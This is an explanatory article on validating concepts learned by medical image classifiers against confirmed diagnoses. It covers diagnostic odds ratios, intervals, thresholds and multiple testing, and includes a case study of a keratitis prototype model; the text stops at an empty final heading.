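# Testing learned visual concepts against confirmed diagnoses with diagnostic odds ratios

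## Learned concepts, clinical signs and what it means to validate one

Some machine-learning models that diagnose disease from medical images also display the visual patterns behind each diagnosis. A learned concept is one such pattern, which the model has learned from data and people see as one unit of the explanation. It may be a kind of lesion or a texture, or something unrelated to the disease, like the tint of one hospital's camera. One way to find out whether a concept is related to the disease is to treat it as a diagnostic test, like a new blood test, and count how often it appears in patients who turned out to have the disease and in those who did not.

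One example is infectious keratitis, an infection of the cornea at the front of the eye. Bacteria, fungi, viruses and amoebae can all cause it, and the right treatment depends on the cause. A doctor photographs the eye through a slit lamp (a microscope with a narrow beam of light) and runs the photograph through a model. The screen shows an outline around a whitish patch with a ragged edge, next to similar patches from earlier fungal infections. Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built a model of this kind in *Enabling Collaborative Clinical Diagnosis of Infectious Keratitis by Integrating Expert Knowledge*.

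A doctor's agreement that the patch looks fungal is only weak evidence that eyes with such patches have fungal infections more often than eyes without them. Testing that requires collecting patients, establishing by other means which of them had a fungal infection, and counting how many in each group had such patches. The doctor's agreement also doesn't show whether the patch affected the model's answer, which can only be determined by examining the model.

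Researchers seldom test explanations formally. Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, cite a systematic review of 490 radiology studies that used deep learning. Of these, 179 offered some explanation of the model's output, but only one measured how good the explanation was. The review covers studies only up to January 2021, so it leaves out most of the recent work on learned concepts.

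### Kinds of learned concept

The main kinds of learned concept differ in how they arise and in whether disease labels play a part.

*Clusters of salient patches* come from a trained image classifier. In *Concept-based Explanation for Fine-grained Images and Its Application in Infectious Keratitis Classification*, Fang, Kuang and colleagues (2020) trained a keratitis classifier on disease labels, cut ten patches per photograph from the regions that most affected its output, and used an algorithm to sort the patches into 32 groups by appearance. The labels influenced which patches were selected, but the algorithm didn't use them to form the groups.

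A *prototype* is a learned concept stored as a vector, a list of numbers that the model compares with each part of a new image. The model uses the similarity to classify the image. Developers train prototypes with disease labels, often with a fixed number of prototypes for each diagnosis.

A *concept vector* represents a concept that a person has chosen in advance. In the method from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), an analyst gathers images that show the concept and random images for contrast, then fits a linear classifier to separate the model's internal activations for the two sets. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Fitting it requires examples of the concept but no disease labels, and the model needs no retraining.

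A *concept bottleneck* model predicts a set of named concepts, then computes the diagnosis from those predictions. Training one usually requires images annotated for each concept as well as for the disease.

*Sparse features* come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal representation from a few active features at a time. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) extracted such features from abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results without outcome labels, then tested them against later diagnoses. The autoencoder can be trained without disease labels even when the underlying model was trained with them.

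The strength of the evidence from a later association depends on how the labels were used. Training with disease labels rewards a prototype for correlating with the disease, so a correlation in the training images is almost certain, and only patients the model has never seen can provide a real test. An autoencoder doesn't reward sparse features for correlating with a disease. But there may be thousands of these features, and if researchers test them all, some will correlate with a disease by chance.

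### Clinical signs and the reference standard

A clinical sign is a visible finding that doctors use in diagnosis. For fungal keratitis, *From Clinical Suspicion to Diagnosis* (Toumasis, Tsantes and colleagues, 2024) lists feathery margins, elevated edges, a rough texture and satellite lesions, which are small spots of infection apart from the main one. *Diagnosing microbial keratitis in different settings* (Leck, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) singles out serrated margins and a raised profile.

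None of these signs can establish the cause alone. Satellite lesions also occur in amoebic infections, and a ring-shaped infiltrate, which suggests an amoeba, can also appear in fungal and bacterial infections. Combinations of signs are more informative. Toumasis and colleagues report an algorithm that puts the probability of fungal infection at 89% when the ulcer has serrated margins and raised slough (dead tissue on its surface) and the chamber behind the cornea contains no fibrin, a clotting protein. That figure would be lower where fungal infection is rarer. In one study they cite, specialists working from photographs correctly told fungal from bacterial infections only 66% of the time. A learned concept that matches a clinical sign therefore matches a fallible test.

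To judge a sign or a concept, researchers need a reference standard. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, defines this as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. It reserves "gold standard" for an error-free method, which few diseases have. The test under evaluation is called the index test, which here is the learned concept.

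For corneal infections, the reference standard is usually a laboratory examination of tissue scraped from the ulcer. The laboratory looks at the scraping under a microscope and tries to grow the organism. Leck and colleagues treat fungal filaments in stained corneal tissue as definitive. If they see none, they accept fungal growth on a culture plate, provided it appears only where the laboratory spread the sample.

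Laboratory confirmation takes longer than a photograph. Fungal cultures show their first growth within 72 hours in 83% of cases and within a week in 97%, according to Toumasis and colleagues, but laboratories sometimes have to keep them for four to six weeks. The same review recommends a biopsy when two rounds of smears and cultures are negative, antibiotics have not helped, and suspicion remains high. Testing can continue for weeks, as it did in the case report *Fungal keratitis caused by a dematiaceous Pleosporales member following ocular trauma*. The referring clinic had found an unidentified fungus in a scraping, but microscopy, culture and a 24-target genetic test were all negative at the first hospital visit. The lesion later grew, and the doctors repeated the scraping on day 51.

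Response to treatment, which comes after the image, can also count as evidence. Fang, Zhou and colleagues required two of three things to accept a diagnosis: a response to the appropriate drug, detection of the pathogen, or typical clinical characteristics. The last criterion is awkward for testing visual concepts. If a feathery border helped to settle the diagnosis, a concept that captures feathery borders will track the diagnosis partly because the researchers counted the same finding twice.

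For diseases that develop slowly, the reference standard may be follow-up. Holland and colleagues looked for diagnosis codes that first appeared in patients' records one to four years after the scan. They acknowledge that hospitals sometimes enter codes late, wrongly or not at all.

One advantage of the delay is that an image from before the diagnosis is less likely to contain traces of the treatment. Durak and colleagues describe how some models for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) learned to rely on the chest drains that doctors insert to treat it.

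Reference standards are sometimes wrong too, and they differ between studies. The case series *Challenges in the diagnosis and management of atypical fungal keratitis* notes that environmental contaminants can cause a false positive culture, and that a scanty sample or earlier medication can cause a false negative one. In *From fields to eyes*, a study of fungal keratitis, doctors diagnosed the disease from a positive smear or positive confocal microscopy, which images the living cornea at high magnification. A study that required a positive culture could classify the same patients differently, which would make the same concept look better or worse.

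### Clinical validity, recognisability and faithfulness

Researchers who call a learned concept "validated" can mean at least three things. A concept is clinically valid if its presence tracks the disease in patients. It is recognisable if clinicians can name it and match it to a known sign. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model used to reach its output. Any one of these can hold without the other two, as some invented examples from the cornea show.

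A sparse feature that activates on a faint haze in eyes that later grow a fungus, and seldom in other eyes, has clinical validity. The same feature is not recognisable if specialists cannot agree on what its strongest examples show. If deleting it also leaves the model's diagnoses unchanged, an explanation that gave it as a reason would be unfaithful.

Redness of the eye, by contrast, is a sign any doctor can name. But it cannot distinguish fungal infections from other types of microbial keratitis, because all patients with the condition have a red eye. If the model also gives redness no weight, an explanation that highlights it shows a sign doctors recognise, but one that neither helps identify fungal infections nor affects the model's prediction.

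An explanation can be faithful to the model even when the concept it identifies is neither a clinical sign nor associated with the disease. Suppose the hospital that supplied most of the fungal cases in the training data used a camera that leaves a bluish band along the edge of the picture. The model learned to raise its fungal score when the band is present, and the explanation correctly points to the band, but no doctor would call it a sign of infection. In a new clinic that uses both this camera and one that leaves no band, whatever the patient's infection, the band is equally common in fungal and bacterial cases, so it does not track the disease. If the test patients had come from the original hospitals, the band would have tracked fungal infection very well, so the result depends heavily on which patients are counted.

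Unrecognised concepts are common. Prostate cancer grading relies on the growth patterns that pathologists see in a biopsy. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) names only 69 of its 2,048 sparse features after such patterns. The other 1,979 have no name, and it is unclear whether they track anything of medical interest. Holland and colleagues linked imaging concepts to future disease and found that radiology reports did not consistently mention nearly half of them. These omissions are limited evidence that radiologists don't recognise the concepts, because they leave out many things they could recognise if asked.

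Durak and colleagues also distinguish plausibility, meaning agreement with what a clinician expects, from faithfulness. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, since nobody can tell these from faithful ones by looking. One response is to build explanations into the model during training. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis*, argue that such explanations align more closely with the model's decision process than those another method adds afterwards. This argument has some support, because a prototype's similarity score enters the calculation of the diagnosis. But the score may carry little weight, and the contour on the screen can mislead about which pixels raised it, because each position in a deep network's internal map draws on a wide area of the image.

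### Counting patients in a two-by-two table

Patient counts can address the question of clinical validity. Each patient goes into one of four cells, based on whether the concept is present in the image and whether the patient has the disease according to the reference standard. The example below uses invented numbers for 80 patients with fungal keratitis and 120 with other corneal infections.

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
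|---|---|---|
| Concept present | *a* = 48 (true positives) | *b* = 18 (false positives) |
| Concept absent | *c* = 32 (false negatives) | *d* = 102 (true negatives) |

This table includes neither the model's diagnosis nor any doctor's opinion of the concept, so researchers could fill in all four cells even for a concept that the model doesn't use.

Sensitivity is the proportion of patients with the disease in whom the concept is present:

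sensitivity = *a* / (*a* + *c*) = 48 / 80 = 60%

Specificity is the proportion of patients without the disease in whom the concept is absent:

specificity = *d* / (*b* + *d*) = 102 / 120 = 85%

So this concept is absent in four in ten fungal infections and present in 15% of the other cases. Both numbers are necessary because a concept present in every photograph would have a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of zero.

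"Present" also has to be defined by a cut-off, because most learned concepts produce a score rather than a yes or no. Lowering the cut-off moves patients from the bottom row of the table to the top, which can raise sensitivity and lower specificity. Researchers who choose it after seeing the results can make a concept look better than it is, so Bossuyt and colleagues ask authors to state whether they fixed it in advance. They also ask for the table. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah et al., 2025) sets out minimum reporting criteria for AI-centred tests.

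The choice of patients for the right-hand column can matter even more. If the 120 people without fungal keratitis had healthy eyes, the ragged patch might appear in only two of them, and specificity would rise from 85% to 98% with no change in the concept or the model. The higher figure would be of little use to a doctor who already knows the eye is infected and needs to identify the cause. Bossuyt and colleagues warn about studies that include only healthy controls, and note that sensitivity and specificity vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had.

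## How the odds ratio, its interval and its significance are calculated

The diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) combines a concept's sensitivity and specificity into one number, which makes it easier to rank many concepts or to compare one with chance. In an invented study of 300 patients with one image each, the concept is present in 40 of the 100 patients with the disease and in 10 of the 200 without it.

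| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | *a* = 40 | *b* = 10 |
| Concept absent | *c* = 60 | *d* = 190 |

Odds compare the patients who have something with those who lack it. Among patients with the disease, the odds that the concept is present are 40 to 60, or 0.667. Among the others they are 10 to 190, or 0.053. The DOR is the first figure divided by the second:

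DOR = (*a* / *c*) / (*b* / *d*) = *ad* / *bc* = (40 × 190) / (10 × 60) = 12.7

The DOR is 1 if the concept is equally common in both groups, and below 1 if it is rarer in patients with the disease. It has no upper limit. In this example the DOR is 12.7, but the concept is eight times as common in patients with the disease, at 40% against 5%.

That factor of eight is the positive likelihood ratio (LR+). The negative likelihood ratio (LR−) makes the same comparison for the absence of the concept:

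LR+ = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.40 / 0.05 = 8.0

LR− = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63

DOR = LR+ / LR− = 12.7

A doctor who knows the odds of disease before looking at the image can multiply them by 8.0 if the concept is present, or by 0.63 if it is absent. Held, Balabdaoui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* that the starting odds cancel when one result is divided by the other. So the DOR is the same whether the disease is common or rare, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Researchers can also recruit as many patients without the disease as they like. With 400 instead of 200, *b* and *d* would both double and the DOR would still be 12.7.

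### The confidence interval

Another 300 patients would give a somewhat different DOR. A 95% confidence interval shows how much that matters: if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Glas, Lijmer and colleagues (2003), in *The diagnostic odds ratio*, give the usual formula. It uses the natural logarithm (ln) of the DOR, because the DOR itself is lopsided, with all the values below 1 squeezed between 0 and 1. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the logarithm, depends only on the four counts:

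SE = √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*) = √(1/40 + 1/10 + 1/60 + 1/190) = 0.383

The logarithm of 12.7 is 2.54, and 2.54 ± 1.96 × 0.383 gives a range from 1.79 to 3.29. Converting back from logarithms gives an interval of about 6.0 to 26.9.

The smallest count, here the ten patients who have the concept but not the disease, contributes most of the uncertainty. Even unlimited patients with the disease would lower the standard error only to 0.324, so a researcher who wanted a narrower interval should look for more patients without the disease.

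Intervals also matter when ranking tests. Glas and colleagues compared three kinds of scan for detecting the spread of ovarian cancer to the lining of the abdomen. Ultrasound had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 93%, while MRI had 95% and 80%, so neither was better on both. They concluded from the DORs, 77 for MRI and 31 for ultrasound, that MRI performed best. But the intervals, 18 to 340 for MRI and 15 to 67 for ultrasound, overlap so much that the ranking is far from certain.

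The same standard error gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the concept and the disease were unrelated. In the example, 2.54 / 0.383 is 6.6, which corresponds to a p-value of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

### Fisher's exact test and empty cells

This formula is an approximation that becomes unreliable when any count is small. Suppose the researchers had run a pilot study a tenth of the size and found the concept in 4 of 10 patients with the disease and 1 of 20 without it. The DOR would still be 12.7, but the interval would run from 1.2 to 136.

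Fisher's exact test gives a p-value without the approximation. It treats the totals as fixed, so 10 of the 30 patients have the disease and 5 have the concept. If the concept and the disease were unrelated, the five patients with the concept would be a random draw from the 30, and there are 142,506 possible draws. Exactly four of the five patients have the disease in 4,200 of these draws, and all five do in another 252. The chance of four or more is therefore 4,452 / 142,506, or 3.1%.

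A two-sided test also counts outcomes in the opposite direction that are no more probable than the observed one. There are none here, because even a draw with no diseased patients has an 11% probability, so the p-value is 0.031. For the full table of 300 patients, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 1 × 10⁻¹³, and the difference from the approximate figure doesn't matter in practice.

If the one patient in the pilot who had the concept but not the disease had also lacked the concept, *b* would be zero and the DOR would require dividing by zero. Glas and colleagues describe the common remedy, which is to add 0.5 to every cell:

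DOR = (4.5 × 20.5) / (0.5 × 6.5) = 28.4

The interval is now 1.3 to 601. The 0.5 is arbitrary, and adding 0.1 instead would give a DOR of 135, so the point estimate deserves little weight. Sparse features, which are active in few images, are likely to produce empty cells, especially when the disease is also rare.

### Equal odds ratios, different errors

A concept with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 40% has the same DOR as the example, which has the reverse. The two would be useful for different things:

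| | Example concept | Reversed concept |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 40% | 95% |
| Specificity | 95% | 40% |
| Missed among 100 patients with the disease | 60 | 5 |
| False alarms among 200 patients without it | 10 | 120 |
| LR+ | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| LR− | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| DOR | 12.7 | 12.7 |

The example concept supports a diagnosis when it appears, but its absence means little. The reversed concept is so common that it is useful mainly when absent, as good evidence against the disease. Glas and colleagues accept that the DOR is less useful when one kind of error matters more than the other, as it usually does in medicine.

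The DOR also doesn't give the probability that a patient with the concept has the disease, known as the positive predictive value. In the example study this is 40 out of 50, or 80%, but only because a third of the patients have the disease. If the prevalence were 1%, 100 of 10,000 people would have the disease, and 40 of those would show the concept. So would 495 of the 9,900 others, or 5%. The positive predictive value would then be 40 / 535, or about 7.5%, with no change in the DOR. In *BIMS-GA*, a study of a biomarker panel for pancreatic cancer, the positive predictive value was 0.90 among the study's patients, but the same likelihood ratios would give 0.46 at a prevalence of 10% and 0.29 at 5%.

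How large does a DOR have to be before a concept is useful for diagnosing individual patients? Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005), in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio in Gauging the Performance*, argue that it must be much larger than the values epidemiologists usually consider strong. They take an odds ratio of 3, roughly the figure for estrogen replacement therapy and cancer of the womb lining. If a marker with that odds ratio gives false positives in 10% of people without the disease, its sensitivity follows from the definition:

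odds of a positive result in the disease = 3 × (0.10 / 0.90) = 0.333

sensitivity = 0.333 / 1.333 = 25%

So the marker misses three-quarters of the patients. A more lenient version that detected 80% of them would wrongly flag almost 60% of the people without the disease. A higher odds ratio reduces these false positives, but slowly. According to *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies*, a yes-or-no marker that detects 80% of patients flags 29% of people without the disease if its odds ratio is 10, and 7% if it is 50.

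A concept with a DOR of 3 is associated with the disease, and since a model seldom relies on one concept, several weak ones can together give a good diagnosis. But a doctor who sees one highlighted patch in a patient's image may take it as strong evidence about that patient, and Pepe and colleagues consider markers this weak inadequate for that use. Fang and colleagues report DORs from about 3 to 35 for their keratitis prototypes, so the prototype with the lowest DOR would be weak evidence by itself.

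A test can also have the same DOR in two groups of patients but different error rates. Pepe and colleagues construct a marker whose odds ratio is about 507 in both men and women, but which gives false positives in 6% of healthy men and 3% of healthy women. Similarly, a concept could have the same DOR at two hospitals but twice the false positive rate at one of them.

Although the DOR doesn't depend on how many patients without the disease the researchers recruit, it depends heavily on which ones. In the earlier table of fungal infections, replacing eyes that had other infections with healthy eyes raised specificity from 85% to 98% and the DOR from 8.5 to 88.5. The DOR rose so much because, as Glas and colleagues show, it climbs steeply when sensitivity or specificity is close to 100%.

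### When a concept counts as present

These calculations assume that researchers have already chosen a threshold for the concept's score, called its activation, above which the concept counts as present. Zero is an obvious threshold for a sparse feature, whose activation is exactly zero in most images. A prototype has no such natural threshold because it usually has some similarity to every image.

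*Dichotomization*, which discusses body mass index, lists several ways to choose a threshold. Researchers can use a percentile of all the values or the median among patients with the disease. They can also choose the value that gives the smallest standard error, or examine the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold.

Whichever method they use, researchers should choose the threshold in one group of patients and calculate the DOR in another. Otherwise they will tend to pick a threshold that happened to work well in their sample. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured this error. They pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants and treated the pool as the whole population, in which the best cut-off was a score of 8. They then drew 1,000 random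 samples at each of several sizes and found the best cut-off in each.

In samples of 100 people, the cut-off that appeared best ranged from 2 to 21, and sensitivity was overestimated by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. When Levis and colleagues used a cut-off of 8 in every sample, the error almost disappeared. Small errors in sensitivity and specificity can change the DOR substantially. The true sensitivity and specificity were 80.4% and 82.0%, which give a DOR of about 19. Adding the average errors for samples of 100 raises it to about 31.

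Choosing the threshold that gives the highest DOR is particularly risky. The DOR climbs steeply at the extremes, so this will lead to a threshold so strict that almost no patient without the disease exceeds it, and the result will depend on a handful of images. The same problem arises if researchers select the concepts themselves by their DORs, an approach that *Using the Diagnostic Odds Ratio to Select Patterns* describes for building an interpretable clinical classifier. This is a reasonable way to choose patterns, but estimating their DORs without bias then requires new patients.

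The threshold should also match what people see. If a screen highlights only the strongest activations but the researchers counted every activation above zero, the DOR applies to a broader concept than the one shown. Holland and colleagues, for example, generated names for their features from images above the 75th percentile of positive activations, and those names may not fit images with weaker activations.

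### The odds ratio per standard deviation

Researchers can avoid a threshold altogether by using logistic regression, a model that relates the odds of disease to the activation itself. Holland and colleagues first rescale each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. They then fit:

ln(odds of disease) = *α* + *β* × (rescaled activation)

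The factor e^*β* is the odds ratio per standard deviation. If it is 2, the model's odds of disease double each time the activation rises by one standard deviation. The 95% interval is e^(*β* ± 1.96 × SE), where SE is the standard error of *β*.

The DOR compares images that have the concept with images that lack it, whereas the odds ratio per standard deviation compares images whose values for the concept differ by one standard deviation. In the example, if the concept is coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, logistic regression without rescaling gives e^*β* = 12.7, which is exactly the DOR. The concept is present in 50 of the 300 images, so the standard deviation of the coded values is √(1/6 × 5/6) = 0.373. For the same data, the odds ratio per standard deviation is therefore 12.7^0.373, or about 2.6.

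No single factor converts a DOR to an odds ratio per standard deviation for every concept. If a concept with a DOR of 12.7 were present in only 1% of images, its odds ratio per standard deviation would be about 1.3. A rare sparse feature can therefore have an odds ratio close to 1 on this scale even though its presence is strongly associated with the disease.

For a continuous marker, the conversion also depends on the threshold. Pepe and colleagues consider a marker whose values follow a bell curve in both groups. Even if its odds ratio is 4 per standard deviation, or 16 per two, a threshold with 10% false positives misses more than 40% of cases. The size of an odds ratio also depends on the units. Glas and colleagues give the example of a formula for predicting abnormal heart rhythms, in which the odds ratio for age is 1.05 per year. That looks negligible, but it compounds to about 7.7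 over 40 years.

Logistic regression also assumes that each step multiplies the odds by the same factor. That may be wrong for a feature that is zero in most patients and matters only when it is strongly active. A good check is to plot the observed disease rate at different levels of activation, as Holland and colleagues do for some features.

Regression has the advantage of allowing other variables, such as age, to be included. It then gives the odds ratio among patients who are alike in those variables, which can differ greatly from the unadjusted one if one of those variables is a confounder.

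### Several images of one patient

The formulas for the interval and the p-value treat every image as independent, but medical datasets often contain several images of the same person. Fang and colleagues calculated their DORs on a keratitis dataset of 1,171 photographs from 161 patients. If one photograph of an eye shows a feathery border, a second photograph of that eye probably will too, so it adds little information.

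In the extreme case, copying every file in the example twice would turn 300 images into 900. The DOR would stay at 12.7, but the interval would narrow to between 8.2 and 19.5, even though the data included no new patients.

Real repeat images fall somewhere between exact copies and new patients. If each patient contributes *m* images, and *ρ* is the correlation between images of the same patient, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor known as the design effect:

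design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Suppose the 300 images in the example came from about 100 patients, with three images each and a correlation of 0.5 between images from the same patient. The design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so the images provide as much information as 150 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.383 to 0.383 × √2 = 0.542, and the interval widens from 6.0–26.9 to about 4.4–36.7. The p-value rises from 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ to about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

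The simplest remedy is to use one image per patient, chosen without regard to the concept. This discards data but makes the standard formulas valid. Researchers can also count a concept as present in a patient if it appears in any of that patient's images, although patients with more images then have more chances to show it.

Resampling by patient, a form of the bootstrap, keeps all the images. A computer draws patients at random with replacement until it has as many as the original study had, includes every image of each patient it draws, and calculates the DOR. After a few thousand repetitions, the interval spans the middle 95% of the results. For logistic regression, cluster-robust standard errors serve the same purpose. But none of these methods can make up for a lack of patients. If the ten false positives in the example came from only four people, the estimate would depend on those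 four.

Holland and colleagues treated repeat CT scans as independent. Their discovery data had 20,391 scans of 14,652 patients, or about 1.4 per patient. If scans of the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the standard errors should be about 10% larger, or somewhat more if a few patients had many scans. The correction would be much larger with seven images per patient.

### Testing many concepts at once

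A p-value below 0.05 is weak evidence when researchers have calculated many p-values. If they test 40 prototypes against four diseases, they run 160 tests. Even if no prototype was related to any of the diseases, about 160 × 0.05 = 8 tests would give a p-value below 0.05 by chance. About half of these would have a DOR above 1 and could be mistaken for discoveries.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 160 pairs, a p-value must fall below 0.05 / 160 ≈ 0.0003 to count as significant. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are related. The example concept would pass easily, but the pilot study's result, with a p-value of 0.031, would not. Many real associations also fail, especially those involving rare concepts or few patients.

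The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It aims to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Researchers sort the *n* p-values from smallest to largest and compare the one at rank *k* with (*k* / *n*) × 0.05. They find the highest rank at which the p-value is within its limit, then declare that result and all those ranked before it significant. Here is an invented case with ten tests:

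| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.010 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.015 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7–10 | 0.20 or more | 0.035–0.050 | No | No |

The second result counts as significant even though it exceeds its own limit, because a later result is within its limit. Six results would be significant without any correction, and only the first would be with Bonferroni. The procedure's guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. It is worth checking whether tests of learned concepts meet this condition, since several concepts may respond to the same part of an image.

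The two methods suit different stages of research. Holland and colleagues used Bonferroni to screen 604,185 pairs, which set the limit at 8.28 × 10⁻⁸, and Benjamini–Hochberg to check the pairs that passed in other patients. The example concept would pass the Bonferroni limit with its original p-value of 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹, but fail once the p-value is corrected for repeat images, which raises it to 3 × 10⁻⁶.

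Corrections work only if researchers count all the tests they ran, including those for concepts they dropped and thresholds they tried. Even then, the results that remain significant tend to have exaggerated DORs. In a study as small as the pilot, a DOR has to be around 11 to reach p < 0.05, so a concept with a true DOR of 4 would be significant only if chance inflated its estimate to nearly three times the true value.

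A p-value is also not the probability that the association is false. Held and colleagues treat a significance test as a diagnostic test for hypotheses, with its own likelihood ratios. Suppose 16 of the 160 associations are real and the study has an 80% chance of detecting each one. At a threshold of 0.05, about 13 of the real associations would be significant, along with about 7 of the other 144. About a third of the significant results would therefore be false positives.

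A small p-value also does not mean that a concept is useful. If a concept were present in 10.9% of 50,000 patients with a disease and 10.0% of 50,000 without it, its DOR would be only 1.1, but its p-value would be about 3 × 10⁻⁶, close to that of the example concept after the correction for repeat images. Pepe and colleagues give a real example from pancreatic cancer. Adding a second blood marker to an established one gave an odds ratio of 2.54 with a p-value of 0.002, but at a false positive rate of 5%, the established marker alone detected 68% of cases and the two together detected 71%.

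## Prototypes for corneal infection tested on confirmed cases

In January 2024, Fang and colleagues applied the DOR to individual prototypes in a model that diagnoses infectious keratitis. Their group of ophthalmologists and computer scientists at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, China, had tried a simpler score for learned concepts four years earlier.

### An earlier score for clusters of patches

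For each of the 32 concepts that they formed from similar patches in 2020, Fang and colleagues measured how often it occurred in bacterial, fungal and herpes infections and in other corneal diseases. They then gave it a specificity score:

specificity score = frequency in the class where the concept is most common / sum of its frequencies in the other three classes

A concept that makes up 12% of the patches from fungal infections and 2% of those from each of the other three classes would score 12 / (2 + 2 + 2) = 2. A concept equally common in all four classes would score 1/3.

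The score has much the same purpose as a DOR, but it counts patches instead of patients and has no confidence interval or p-value. The patches also came only from training photographs that the classifier had diagnosed correctly, so the count omits any photographs that a concept led the classifier to misdiagnose.

To see whether the concepts matched clinical signs, the researchers visually compared examples from each class with a physician's reading. They judged one concept in a bacterial infection to be exactly the infiltrate the physician had described, but they did not count matches and mismatches across the dataset. Physicians' readings are also an unreliable standard for these photographs. Xu, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Sequential Feature Learning in Clinical Image Classification of Infectious Keratitis*, showed 120 photographs from the same hospital's archive to 421 ophthalmologists,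 who on average chose the correct diagnosis from four options only 49% of the time.

The 2020 study also tested whether the concepts helped a classifier. Accuracy was 78.6% without them, 80.5% with all 32, and 84.8% with the 12 that had the highest specificity scores. But the researchers tried nine selections on the same test photographs, and accuracy didn't change smoothly with the number of concepts. It was 83.4% with the top four, 80.7% with the top seven and 81.6% with the top 15. The test photographs came from only 120 patients, so chance could explain much of this variation, and the best of nine results probably overstates the benefit.

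### How the 2024 model reaches a diagnosis

The newer model, the knowledge-guided diagnosis model (KGDM), has prototypes built into the classifier. It adapts ProtoPNet, an earlier network that classifies an image by comparing parts of it with learned examples.

A standard image network called ResNet50 first converts the photograph into a grid of 12 × 12 positions, with 2,048 numbers at each. The model has 40 prototypes, ten for each of four infections: amoebic, bacterial, fungal and herpes simplex. Each prototype is also a list of 2,048 numbers. The model compares it with all 144 positions using cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two lists and is 1 when they point in the same direction:

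similarity = (prototype · position) / (length of prototype × length of position)

The highest of the 144 similarities is the prototype's activation for that photograph. The model multiplies it by a learned weight and adds up the results for the ten prototypes of each infection:

score for an infection = Σ (weight × highest similarity)

A final step converts the four scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The weights cannot be negative, so a fungal prototype can only raise the fungal score.

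In one example, a region has a similarity of 0.858 to a fungal prototype with a weight of 3.347, so it contributes 2.872 to the fungal score. The next two contributions are 0.422 and 0.381. The study gives the total as 13.216, but if these are the three largest of the ten contributions, the total cannot exceed about 6.3, so at least one of the published numbers must be wrong.

A second branch of the network gives each of the four infections a number for how much evidence the photograph contains, with 1 meaning none. If the numbers are 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 2.5, the third infection has a probability of 5.5 / 16, or 34%, and the uncertainty is 4 / 16, or 25%. If all four are 1, the uncertainty is 100%. During training, an evidential loss penalises wrong predictions and any evidence for infections the patient doesn't have. This is meant to let the model give no diagnosis when a photograph shows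 none of the four infections.

This branch uses the same 12 × 12 grid as the prototypes, so training it also changes what the prototypes respond to. It seems to improve accuracy more than the prototypes do. In new patients, the evidential loss alone raised ResNet50's area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) from 0.759 to 0.820, and the prototypes alone raised it to 0.782. The full model reached 0.836.

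### The patients and their diagnoses

For training, Fang and colleagues chose 3,223 photographs of 591 patients from a pool of 35,361. They excluded unclear diagnoses, infections with more than one organism, and photographs that no longer showed typical features. They argue that without such strict selection, poor examples could lead the model to learn spurious prototypes.

They calculated the DORs on a separate group, which they enrolled prospectively, meaning that they recruited patients as they arrived at the hospital. These patients came with blurred vision and eye irritation or pain between May 2021 and June 2022. The 1,171 photographs include 471 of the four infections:

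| Diagnosis | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Amoebic keratitis | 88 |
| Bacterial keratitis | 92 |
| Fungal keratitis | 138 |
| Herpes simplex keratitis | 153 |
| Other corneal diseases | 554 |
| No obvious abnormality | 146 |

The number of patients is less certain, because the study's main table lists 161 but its supplement describes 336 enrolled patients without explaining the difference. If the researchers dropped the other 175 because their diagnoses were unclear, the remaining patients would be easier to classify than those in an ordinary clinic. The study reports that the ophthalmologists who labelled the training data also labelled these photographs, using the same rule, but it does not report whether they applied the same exclusions.

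That rule requires two pieces of evidence, and typical appearance can be one of them. A patient whose ulcer looked fungal and healed on antifungal drugs would therefore count as a fungal case even if no laboratory had found a fungus. Xu and colleagues had used an earlier version of the rule. The more diagnoses relied on appearance, the more the rule favours prototypes of typical features.

The study doesn't report that number, but Wang, Woodward and colleagues (2026) published something close to it in *Multimodal Knowledge Aggregation for Microbial Keratitis*. Of their 1,645 patients in India and the United States, 58.5% had a positive laboratory result on record, 18.0% did not, and the information was unavailable for the rest.

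### The reported odds ratios

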